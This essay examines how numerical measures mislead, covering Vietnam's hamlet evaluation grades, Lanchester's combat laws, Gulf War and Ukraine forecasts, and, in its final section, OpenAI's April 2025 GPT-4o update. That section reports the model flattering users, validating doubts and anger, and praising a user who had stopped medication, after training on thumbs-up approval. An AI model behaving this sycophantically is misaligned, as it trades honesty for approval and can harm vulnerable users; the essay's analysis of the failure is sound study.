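However, the correlations of 0.53 may overstate convergent validity, because agreement is much weaker evidence when both measures rely on the same informants. Forty-five percent of the advisers said they got information from village and hamlet chiefs, so some of the agreement on security may come from advisers repeating what the chiefs had told them. The analysts' grades don't provide a separate check either, because they had to fall between those of the villagers and the chiefs.

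Some errors in single hamlets did not cancel out in the national total, because advisers were consistently more optimistic about development than the other sources were. Pool and colleagues replied, correctly, that a steady bias does not distort a trend, but their own data give reasons to doubt that the bias was steady. In June 1967, the month after officials revised the system, between 68% and 91% of advisers changed their grades, depending on the region, up from between 30% and 70% in the months before. Half of the advisers also changed some of their predecessor's grades in their first month. Someone in Saigon following the trend would have seen the effects of the revised form and of new advisers mixed with changes in the hamlets.

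The study recommended that advisers mark a grade with an asterisk if it had changed only because they had changed their mind about the hamlet. This was a sensible idea, since it would have taken little work and let analysts calculate the trend without those revisions.

Advisers also had the least direct knowledge of the places where control was most in doubt. Seven of the 11 who considered security in their district low visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who considered it high.

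### Loyalty and lasting control

Several advisers complained that the system gave them no way to record whether people were loyal to the government or how active civic organisations were. They also pointed out that private business often did more than government programmes to give people a stake in the existing order. The indicators mostly covered what the government was doing in a hamlet, which is easier for an outsider to observe than what residents think of it.

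The worksheet's indicators on government administration came closest to measuring loyalty. Advisers' and villagers' grades had a correlation of 0.38 on Viet Cong military incidents, but 0.05 on the government's response to popular aspirations and 0.00 on the quality of government management. Villagers may have been afraid to criticise officials in front of strangers, so their answers aren't a perfect standard. Still, an adviser's grade for how well the government was running a hamlet gave practically no indication of what its residents would say.

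The grades were also a poor guide to whether control would last, because they described the hamlet as it was that month. One of the security indicators was the help a hamlet received from friendly forces based outside it. Two hamlets might both get a B for security, one because its residents support a capable local militia and the other because an American battalion is based nearby. If the battalion moves away, the second hamlet may fall to the Viet Cong within weeks. Its grade will drop then, too late to be of much use as a warning.

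The study found little sign that dishonest reporting caused these gaps. Only one of the 40 advisers said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades, and only two reported pressure from a South Vietnamese district chief, which they said they had resisted. These are officers' own accounts to a team working for the Army, so they may understate the problem. On security, though, advisers were if anything slightly more pessimistic than the other sources. Pool and colleagues also warned that if senior commanders put more emphasis on the system, advisers might take it as a call to show progress. Campbell's law describes this kind of pressure, which seems to have been weak in 1967. The system failed to record loyalty even though most advisers were apparently trying to be accurate.

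Some evidence also suggests that the system drew attention to neglected subjects. Fourteen of the 40 advisers wanted to keep the report monthly, and they generally said it forced them to keep up with non-military matters in their district. A form with questions about schools and welfare was probably an improvement for an infantry officer who would otherwise have thought mainly about ambushes. Pool and colleagues also found that almost nobody in the field used the results to manage anything. Staff at the regional headquarters mostly used them to prepare briefings, and complained that there was too much information and that the rating scheme was too complex. If the grades were crowding out attention to loyalty in 1967, this was probably happening among the people who read the totals in Saigon and Washington, since the advisers knew what the grades left out.

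### Many numbers and one secretary

Daddis calls it an "inaccurate simplification" to claim, as he says most histories of the war do, that the Army simply used body counts to measure its effectiveness. The Army also tried to measure progress in pacification and in training South Vietnamese forces. The systems he lists include separate evaluations of the South Vietnamese armed forces and of local territorial forces, a monthly evaluation by senior advisers, and a Pacification Attitude Analysis System, which suggests that attitudes received some attention. Daddis, who titles one chapter "Measurements Without Objectives", puts more weight on the difficulty officers had in finding useful measures for an unfamiliar kind of war.

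More indicators don't solve the problem if nobody knows how to interpret them. If attacks in a district fall by half, the government may have driven the Viet Cong out, or the Viet Cong may control the district so firmly that they have nobody left to fight. A rising body count could likewise mean that the enemy is being worn down or that there are more enemy soldiers to kill. Someone who knows the district has to judge which explanation is right, because comparing the two figures doesn't settle it.

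*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a short history of how the US military assesses its operations, calls McNamara the main driving force behind this reliance on data. He had worked in a statistical unit of the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and then used similar methods to help rescue the Ford Motor Company. He believed that field data could precisely measure progress in Vietnam too. Mushen and Schroden describe body counts, the HES and a series called the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports as the three main forms of his approach.

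The case against McNamara is strongest on his demand for figures. It is weaker on the emphasis on attrition, because he helped set attrition as one of the goals at Honolulu, but Westmoreland chose to put it first. McNamara also does not seem to have trusted favourable figures blindly. When President Johnson asked him in December 1965 whether it was true that nothing they did militarily would make victory sure, he agreed and said that they had been too optimistic. The HES fits the McNamara fallacy less well than the body count does, because McNamara considered politics, schools and welfare important enough to ask for a system that covered them. The HES grades are closer to the arbitrary numbers in Yankelovich's second step.

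### Keeping the context

Mushen and Schroden also argue that the emphasis on numbers left no room for qualitative judgement. This is not quite right about the HES, because every grade in its first version was an officer's judgement. But Saigon received only the letter grade, without the officer's reasons. For the Delta hamlet, headquarters received an E and a D, but not what the adviser knew about the medical station and the Catholic school.

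Connable (2012) makes this kind of loss central to his criticism in *Embracing the Fog of War*. Drawing mainly on Vietnam and Afghanistan, he argues that counterinsurgency is too unpredictable for a headquarters to assess by adding up figures from the field. The same indicator can mean different things in different places, and adding the figures together removes the local information needed to interpret them. He proposes *contextual assessment* instead, which keeps information connected to the local circumstances that give it meaning. For the Delta hamlet, such a report might say that the government runs a good clinic nearby, that the Church runs the school and that the adviser doubts the militia would fight without American support.

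This would be much more informative about one hamlet but harder to use for 12,000. Nobody in Saigon could have read that many descriptions every month, so officers at each level would have had to summarise the reports from below. An optimistic officer could leave out the doubts about the militia. Mushen and Schroden report that in recent wars some commanders have chosen metrics and shaped assessments to support the message they wanted to give. Written summaries would be at least as easy to shape, and they would make provinces harder to compare.

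Going back to unaided judgement has its own problems. By the end of the Vietnam War, according to Mushen and Schroden, policymakers and defence leaders had dismissed the whole assessment process as useless, and the military largely returned to older methods such as the commander's estimate. When it fought insurgencies again in Iraq and Afghanistan, it went back to quantitative methods and had much the same trouble with local context.

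Pool and colleagues had suggested a compromise in 1968, which was to keep the monthly grades and add five or six detailed case studies, each examining a hamlet and the adviser who rated it. They did not know whether advisers or villagers were right about development, and more grades would not have settled the question. A case study could have shown, for instance, whether an adviser gave a hamlet a B because he knew about improvements that residents took for granted, or because he had spoken only to its chief.

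## Predicting wars from counts of men and weapons

Planners trying to predict a future war have even less to work with than those who used body counts and hamlet grades to assess a war already under way. The easiest things to count are each side's soldiers, tanks and aircraft. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought in the Napoleonic Wars, objected to predicting wars from such counts in *On War* (1832).

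In Book Two, Clausewitz complains that earlier theorists considered only physical quantities, although courage, fear and judgement affect everything armies do. He adds that they looked for fixed values where almost everything is uncertain, and studied the actions of one side when war is a continuous interaction between two. One theorist began with several real concerns, including how an army would feed itself, replace its losses and retreat if necessary. He combined them in the idea of a base of operations, then replaced the base with its length, and finally the length with the angle between the base and the army. Each substitution made the theory easier to calculate but removed some of what a general needed to know, and Clausewitz thought the resulting geometry was useless.

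In Book Three of *On War*, Clausewitz treats superior numbers as the most general principle of victory, but he insists that other things can outweigh them.

### The factor in Lanchester's square law

In 1914 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed equations for a battle in which every soldier can aim at any enemy. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers still fighting on each side, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the rates at which one soldier from each side puts enemies out of action. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the size of the other:

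$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

So $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also makes the enemy divide its fire among more targets.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones until one side has nobody left. Since 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, the larger side wins with 600 survivors. The smaller side can make up for its numbers if its soldiers are better, but each of them has to be (1,000/800)², or about 1.56, times as effective to reach parity. The result changes as follows with the effectiveness of the smaller side's soldiers relative to the larger side's:

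| Relative effectiveness | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Larger side wins with 600 survivors |
| 1.25 | Larger side wins with 447 survivors |
| 1.56 | Parity |
| 2 | Smaller side wins with 374 survivors |

A staff officer could count both forces exactly and still not know who would win, because the outcome also depends on how effectively each side fights. He could measure some of what goes into that effectiveness, such as how fast a rifle fires or how often soldiers hit a target on a range. But he couldn't measure how well those soldiers would aim under bombardment, or whether their officers would put them in the right place. A prediction that leaves effectiveness out gives the same answer as one that assumes the two sides are equally effective.

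The square law is also an assumption. In a narrow pass where only a few soldiers from each side can fight at once, a larger force can't concentrate its fire, and Lanchester's other law, the linear law, fits better. The smaller side then needs soldiers only 1.25 times as effective. If its soldiers are 1.5 times as effective, it wins under the linear law and loses under the square law, so a planner has to know how the two sides will fight as well as how effective their soldiers are.

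### Marshall's objection to lists of forces

Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst, made a similar point about whole countries in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966). He observed that most attempts to measure military power only tabulated the men under arms, the weapons of each type and so on, which he called an evasion of the problem. A government that asks about military power wants to know whether its forces could deal with another country's forces in a particular conflict, and it would have to guess the answer from a tabulation.

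The outcome of a war depends on where the two sides fight, which bases they can use and how well they can supply their troops. It also depends on how well they use their forces. Marshall's example is the German attack of 1940, which quickly defeated French and British forces even though the two sides were about equal in numbers and equipment. The calculations analysts can carry out tend to assume that both sides handle their forces equally well. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for the human error, misguided doctrine and stodgy planning of real wars.

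He also doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is more powerful than B, and B more powerful than C, then A is more powerful than C. Country A might control the sea that B's trade depends on, and B might be able to invade C by land, while C lies out of A's reach. No index of military power could represent these three countries correctly, because an index gives each country a single number, and the ordering of numbers is always transitive.

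Marshall still saw value in calculation. He thought the most sophisticated estimates came from cost-effectiveness studies, which compare how alternative US forces would perform against a likely enemy in a range of possible wars, though someone has to decide how much weight to give each war. He also described an attempt to map how far into Asia the transport systems of the United States and China could each support a given number of units, which a count of divisions cannot show. Even in difficult areas such as India's northern borders, the line where the two were equal lay well inside the continent, contrary to what many people assumed.

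Marshall also suspected that counting the enemy's forces affected what countries bought. If an opponent acquired bombers, planners tended to ask for more bombers, when better air defences might have been more useful. He conjectured that matching the enemy spared planners uncertain calculations about what would happen in a war, and let them concentrate on keeping their organisations healthy through years of small peacetime budgets. Although Yankelovich named the fallacy after McNamara, Marshall thought McNamara's Pentagon had improved on this crude counting by choosing weapons for their expected results in particular conflicts.

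Marshall most wanted to know how military organisations behave. Analysts usually explained the Soviet Union's forces by assuming that a unified leadership had chosen them to suit its doctrine. Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus reconstructed how those forces had developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and Marshall concluded that the usual explanations were substantially wrong. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against spending more on rockets, for example, he was probably speaking for the tank forces, but Western analysts treated the argument as his personal view of modern war. Marshall also pointed to a RAND planning game in which the players designed forces far more efficient and coherent than any real country's. He doubted that anyone could forecast an opponent's forces more than four or five years ahead without a better understanding of military bureaucracies.

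These ideas contributed to *net assessment*, which compares how two sides would interact in a conflict, including their habits and weaknesses as well as their weapons. Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than 40 years, starting in October 1973. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) reports that he had formed most of his ideas about the method before he took the job. The 1966 paper makes a strong case that tabulations leave out important variables, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them, and Marshall acknowledged that much of the knowledge he wanted did not yet exist.

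### The 3-to-1 rule and the base of sand

Planners interpreted force counts using a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. In the late 1980s, analysts argued about this rule because it affected whether they thought NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. The political scientist John Mearsheimer defended it as a rough average for local battles between armies of similar quality. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, replied that it lacked historical support.

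Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, report that the outcomes of past battles have no relationship to the raw ratio of forces. The outcomes do make sense once a model adjusts the forces for terrain, preparation and differences in organisation and training. But they caution that analysts may not know the values of these variables before a war, so a model may describe old battles well and still be unreliable for predicting new ones.

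Numbers may still matter even if the historical record shows no relationship between force ratios and victory. Generals usually choose when to attack. A general with few troops will tend to attack only if he has some other advantage, such as surprise or better training, while a general with poor troops may wait until he has many more of them. The record will then contain victories at low ratios and defeats at high ones, even if an extra thousand soldiers would have helped in every battle. This makes the 3-to-1 rule difficult to confirm or refute from a list of battles. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whose argument The Dupuy Institute summarises, points out that nobody has found empirical support for either the rule or Lanchester's theory.

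The "base of sand" in Davis and Blumenthal's title is the weak evidence behind the US Defense Department's combat models. The paper grew out of a 1989 workshop of people who had built and used these models. They complained that simulations of ground combat typically calculated attrition in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes hidden in the data, even though history suggests that these factors strongly influence who wins.

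Officers who trained on the war games learned that offensives fail without a big numerical advantage, because the models underweighted surprise and rapid manoeuvre. Light infantry always scored poorly when analysts compared types of division, although more detailed analysis that included terrain could show it to be very cost-effective for some missions. When NATO governments asked in 1989 how few divisions they could safely keep, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and at first the analysts did not discuss the uncertainty or even acknowledge that they disagreed.

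Adding detail did not necessarily help. Many organisations preferred to fund models that simulated individual weapons, but these had more uncertain parameters and often predicted attrition far higher than in any real war. Davis and Blumenthal wanted more historical research, field experiments and systematic interviews with experienced officers. They also wanted people to use models to explore what might happen and to record subjective as well as objective knowledge. In 1975, an analyst writing for RAND had already called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

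### The Gulf War of 1991

Davis and Blumenthal updated their paper in February 1991, during a war that tested such models. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August, and a US-led coalition attacked on 17 January. After 38 days of bombing, the coalition's ground forces routed the Iraqi army in about 100 hours. The United States had 148 people killed in action and 467 wounded, according to the official figures in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016).

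Most forecasts were much higher. The table below combines the figures in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) with those that Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, gave for his preferred scenario in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991). Barry Posen, another political scientist, used casualty rates from earlier wars.

| Forecast | Method | US killed | US killed and wounded |
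|---|---|---|---|
| Military medical staff | Official planning estimate | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Epstein | Combat model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Posen | Casualty rates in earlier wars | 1,000 (lower estimate) | 4,000–10,000 |
| Dupuy | Combat model built on past battles | 1,154 | 5,759 |
| Mearsheimer | Qualitative comparison | Under 1,000 | None given |
| Actual result | | 148 | 615 |

The official estimate was about 33 times the actual number of casualties. As late as mid-February, the Army's personnel command was forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

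*Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) examines the tools available to planners at Third Army, the headquarters responsible for the Army's part of the campaign. One was a table of daily loss percentages for different types of operation. For a division attacking a fortified zone, it gave battle losses of 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. For a five-day attack by 100,000 soldiers, a planner who applied these percentages to their original strength would expect 19,100 casualties. The official forecast may have come from a different calculation, but a planner could easily have reached a similar figure this way.

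The table's figures did not depend on the enemy, so a planner would have got 19,100 whether the defenders were a well-trained Soviet army or Iraqi conscripts with Soviet equipment. The Army instructed officers in its manuals to consider morale and leadership, but left this to subjective judgement and did not explain how it should change the figures. Anderson adds that many planners, including the US commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, overestimated the Iraqis because Iraq had spent most of the previous decade fighting Iran. So part of the error came from poor judgement about the Iraqis' quality, which the tables could not correct.

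Dupuy's company, whose work The Dupuy Institute later continued, tried to estimate quality from past battles. Its main database covered 752 engagements between roughly division-sized forces. For each side, the company considered whether the force accomplished its mission, how many casualties it inflicted relative to its own, and how much ground it gained. The company also treated the share of a force that surrendered as an indicator of its will to keep fighting.

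Suppose two armies meet several times with similar numbers and weapons, on ground that favours neither. If one of them repeatedly wins and inflicts twice as many casualties as it suffers, the method attributes the difference to its greater combat effectiveness. This single factor covers leadership, training, morale, experience and logistics. The method doesn't separate their contributions, so nobody has to rate a general's leadership. But the factor may also include luck and anything else the model leaves out.

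For the Gulf War, Dupuy looked at how Iraqi forces had performed since 1941 and estimated that US troops were about twice as effective. He then tripled that estimate to account for American air power, making the ratio six to one. His forecast assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops and 435,000 coalition troops, so a simple count put Iraq slightly ahead. Applying the factor of two to the whole coalition would give it an advantage of 1.8 to one, and the factor of six would raise that to 5.4 to one.

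Dupuy did far better than the Army, but he still predicted more than nine times the actual number of casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his estimates for different scenarios with a margin of error of plus or minus 50%. The actual total was below that range in every scenario that included a ground attack. Dupuy later said he had underestimated the air campaign, the surprise of the Iraqi forces and the superiority of the coalition's troops.

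The basic counts were also wrong, and a better estimate of quality would not have corrected them. A later US Air Force survey put the Iraqi army in and near Kuwait at 336,000 in January, and bombing and desertion had reduced it to between 200,000 and 220,000 by the time of the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000 ground troops, so it outnumbered the Iraqis by roughly 2.5 to one.

Some later comparisons make the model look more accurate than it was. Anderson takes a forecast of 3,337 casualties and scales it down to a five-day ground war, which gives 540, within 4% of the total he uses. But nobody knew before the war that the ground fighting would be so short. After the war, Dupuy recalculated the ground casualties with new assumptions about Iraqi effectiveness, surprise and the bombing, and got 496, close to the actual number. This shows only that the model could fit the result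 once he knew what had happened, the limitation that Davis and Blumenthal described.

Newspapers at the time singled out Mearsheimer for his accuracy. He had used no model, but had compared the quality of the two armies and predicted a victory within a week. This was much closer to the ground war's real length than Epstein's 15 to 21 days or Posen's 20. His success on casualties is less impressive than it looks, because "fewer than 1,000 killed" is an upper limit and Posen's lower estimate was 1,000. Mearsheimer would have been right with 148 deaths or with 900, whereas a specific number could have been too high or too low.

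The Army also had some excuses. Marshall had noted that planners build safety margins into estimates of what they will need, and the personnel command was trying to work out how many replacements to prepare. Such margins make sense because spare hospital beds waste money, but a shortage loses lives. The earliest estimates probably also assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force, a plan the administration rejected partly because it feared heavy casualties. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that overestimates of Iraq's abilities led to a huge amount of bombing, which may have helped keep American losses low.

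These excuses don't fully explain why the estimate was still 20,000 after the plan had changed and Iraqi forces had been bombed for weeks. The overestimate was also expensive. Anderson reports that the Army Reserve prepared 10,000 hospital beds and called up all or part of its 24 augmentation hospitals. A safety margin is reasonable if everyone recognises it as one, but in the autumn of 1990 the public took similar figures as predictions of how many Americans would die or be wounded.

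### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western intelligence agencies detected the preparations and published their conclusions. Forecasts of how the war would go were much less accurate. In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cohen and O'Brien conclude that experts grossly overestimated Russia's military capabilities and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively. Many expected a quick and decisive Russian victory, and Cohen and O'Brien find these experts' confidence as remarkable as their error.

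These analysts most clearly underweighted Ukraine's will to resist. Cohen and O'Brien, quoted in the column *How Western intelligence agencies helped Vladimir Putin*, argue that professional soldiers with sophisticated technology don't always defeat people with strong motivation and belief in themselves. If they did, the United States would have done better in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The analysts also underweighted the gap between the forces Russia appeared to have and what those forces could do in a real war.

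In *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024), an article based on the study, Cohen and O'Brien note that many of the analysts were political scientists who followed Russian military affairs. Their focus on Russia matters because, as Marshall insisted, military power is relative. Someone who has spent years studying the Russian army may know a lot about its equipment and doctrine but little about how hard Ukrainians would fight.

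According to Cohen and O'Brien, pessimism about Ukraine restricted the military aid it received before the war, since aid seemed pointless if the fighting would be over in weeks. Once the war began, some of Ukraine's allies hesitated to send advanced weapons, partly because they thought Ukraine would lose before it could use them. This mistake was potentially more harmful than the excess of hospital beds in 1991, because withholding weapons could have helped the forecast come true.

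The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) criticises the study, arguing that the start, course and end of a war are inherently hard to predict. This is a fair defence of analysts who got the result wrong, but not of those who were certain. If wars are so unpredictable, the experts should have given Ukraine a reasonable chance. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* supports the study and complains that the media still quote many of the same analysts.

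The failure to account for will to fight looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. In August 2021, six months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Afghan government's army collapsed against the Taliban, although it was larger on paper. An analyst who had just seen this could reasonably have doubted that another army with Western support would hold out. Will to fight mattered in both wars, but it was weak in the Afghan army and strong in Ukraine's. Analysts therefore needed evidence about Ukrainians in particular, beyond a general rule that motivated defenders do better than expected.

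### Putting will to fight into a model

In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010), Davis argues that modellers should include "soft factors" of this kind, even though critics think they make a model less rigorous. RAND attempted this in *Will to Fight* (2018), a study led by Ben Connable, who had earlier criticised the aggregation of metrics in counterinsurgency. It provides a framework for assessing a military unit's will to fight, with factors ranging from the motives of individual soldiers to leadership, cohesion and the support of the wider society. When Connable and his colleagues added such factors to combat simulations, the results changed, often substantially.

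This shows that the omission affects the simulations' results, but not that the new results are more accurate. To test their accuracy, someone would have to rate armies before they fight and compare the forecasts with what happens. Until then, a cohesion score of 3 out of 5 might be the sort of arbitrary number that Yankelovich warned about in his second step. Dupuy's approach at least bases the score on how an army has fought before, but this works poorly for an army that has changed a lot or hasn't fought recently.

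Giving a range of values may be more honest than giving a single score. In the Lanchester example, suppose officers who know the smaller force think its soldiers are between 1.2 and 2 times as effective as the enemy's. At 1.2, the larger side wins with 482 survivors, and at 2, the smaller side wins with 374. The commander should conclude that either side could win, and that it would be worth finding out whether the true figure is above 1.56, the threshold for the smaller side to win. The formula gives him that threshold, but he needs the officers' judgement to estimate whether their soldiers exceed it.

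Neither war shows that judgement is generally better than calculation. The worst forecasts of the Gulf War came from official planners, whose tables left out the enemy's quality, and Dupuy's model did much better because it estimated it. The failed forecasts about Ukraine that Cohen and O'Brien describe were mostly experts' published judgements, though counts of Russian weapons may have influenced them. Biddle notes that predictions based on how armies use their forces also have a poor record, and research comparing expert judgement with formulas is another reason not to rely on experts alone. Two wars are a small sample, but they give a government good reason to reject a forecast that leaves out training, leadership and will to fight, and much less reason to reject one because it uses numbers.

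## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had scored well, and OpenAI put those scores ahead of a vague warning from some of the people who had tried it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was far too *sycophantic*, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of honest or useful answers.

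Much of what is known about the case comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Besides complimenting people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking so clearly and powerfully.

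### What the checks showed

OpenAI had a routine for reviewing updates. It ran *offline evaluations*, which score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and finished with an *A/B test*, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. The checks came out as follows:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
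| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No reason to block the launch |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the company's standards talk to the model at length | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
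| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed in the launch process | No result |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. A user who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan isn't misusing the model. OpenAI also evaluated some other kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, but mainly used those evaluations to track progress.

Sycophancy was a known risk and not especially hard to measure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, told them not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.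 But OpenAI hadn't made a sycophancy score part of its launch process, and the metrics it did have didn't make the omission obvious.

### Training on approval

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

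A simplified example shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary signal. Let $P$ be a reply's rating on the primary signal, $U$ its rating for user approval, and $w$ the weight on approval:

$$R = (1-w)P + wU$$

Suppose a candid reply has $P = 0.8$ and $U = 0.5$, while a flattering one has $P = 0.6$ and $U = 0.9$. At $w = 0.2$, the candid reply gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours candour. At $w = 0.4$, they get 0.68 and 0.72, so training favours flattery. The two replies score equally at $w = 1/3$, where the primary signal still has twice the weight of approval.

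The example also fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own. If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to approval, both would pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they would cause the model to flatter users.

A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, who has a stake in the answer and so may approve of flattery. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert, a researcher who writes about training methods, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A stranger rating that reply would have less reason to enjoy the praise. Users also rate one reply at a time, so their ratings can miss that a compliment that is pleasant once may become tiresome or harmful when repeated. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter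 statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI then judged the result by much the same kind of approval. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well even if its answers had not improved.

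User approval also influenced the choice of model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. If flattery increases both preference and daily return, choosing the version that scores best on them will tend to favor one that flatters.

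Returning users are still reasonable evidence of usefulness, as an OpenAI spokesperson argued to the newspaper, since few people go back to a tool that doesn't help them. But in a month-long trial with 981 people, part of an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. Either way, a rise in daily use could come partly from people who are doing badly.

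### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether some testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had positive evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong call.

OpenAI had good reasons to launch the update. Lambert estimates that it had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all favourable. He adds that models often feel odd, and that testers can find it very hard to identify what is wrong or even to be sure that anything is. According to OpenAI, some testers were more concerned about tone and style, which could have been a matter of taste. A company that stopped every launch over such unease would release very little, and would hold back updates that fix other faults.

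Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel something is off in half of the sound updates and 90% of the faulty ones. When testers are uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is then about 9%, so their unease is usually a false alarm. Good A/B results would lower that chance to about 3% if they were three times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one. But if the fault is flattery, the A/B results will look good either way, so the chance stays at about 9%.

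A 9% risk probably justifies delaying an update by a few days when the product has 500 million weekly users, though it doesn't justify abandoning the update. The case for a delay is stronger because OpenAI could have used the time to find out what was bothering the testers. The testers could have written down the replies that felt wrong, and other staff could have checked how often similar ones occurred. The decision to trust the numbers was understandable, but it was a mistake to treat the A/B test as independent evidence against the testers' concerns. OpenAI could have spotted this mistake at the time because it knew what it had trained the model on.

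Later reporting makes the decision harder to defend. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, because a discussion among colleagues isn't necessarily a formal finding in a launch review. The employees were also speaking after the failure, when a vague worry can seem more precise than it was. If they are right, though, the testers had correctly identified the fault, and OpenAI had more to go on than a feeling. Sycophancy was then outweighed in the launch decision rather than missed in testing.

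Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest failure in the episode to be trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. A better reward signal would have prevented the sycophancy, but the same launch process could still have let through the next fault that the tests didn't measure.

### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

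The rollback did not end the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although chief executive Sam Altman had publicly described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version. The company again accepted known flattery in exchange for measured gains, this time after it had seen what could go wrong.

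Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so these cases can't be evidence about HH alone. They are better evidence that the launch process should have included checks for the broader tendency toward sycophancy.

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

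This rule addresses the mistake directly by giving testers' judgement a formal place beside the scores. But OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts must be or who decides. Those details matter a great deal if testers often feel mild unease. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not explained who authorised the April update or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

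### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with its next main model in August, included scores for sycophancy. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the version of GPT-5 that replaced it scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B result is valuable because it comes from real conversations and measures sycophancy directly, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits do not.

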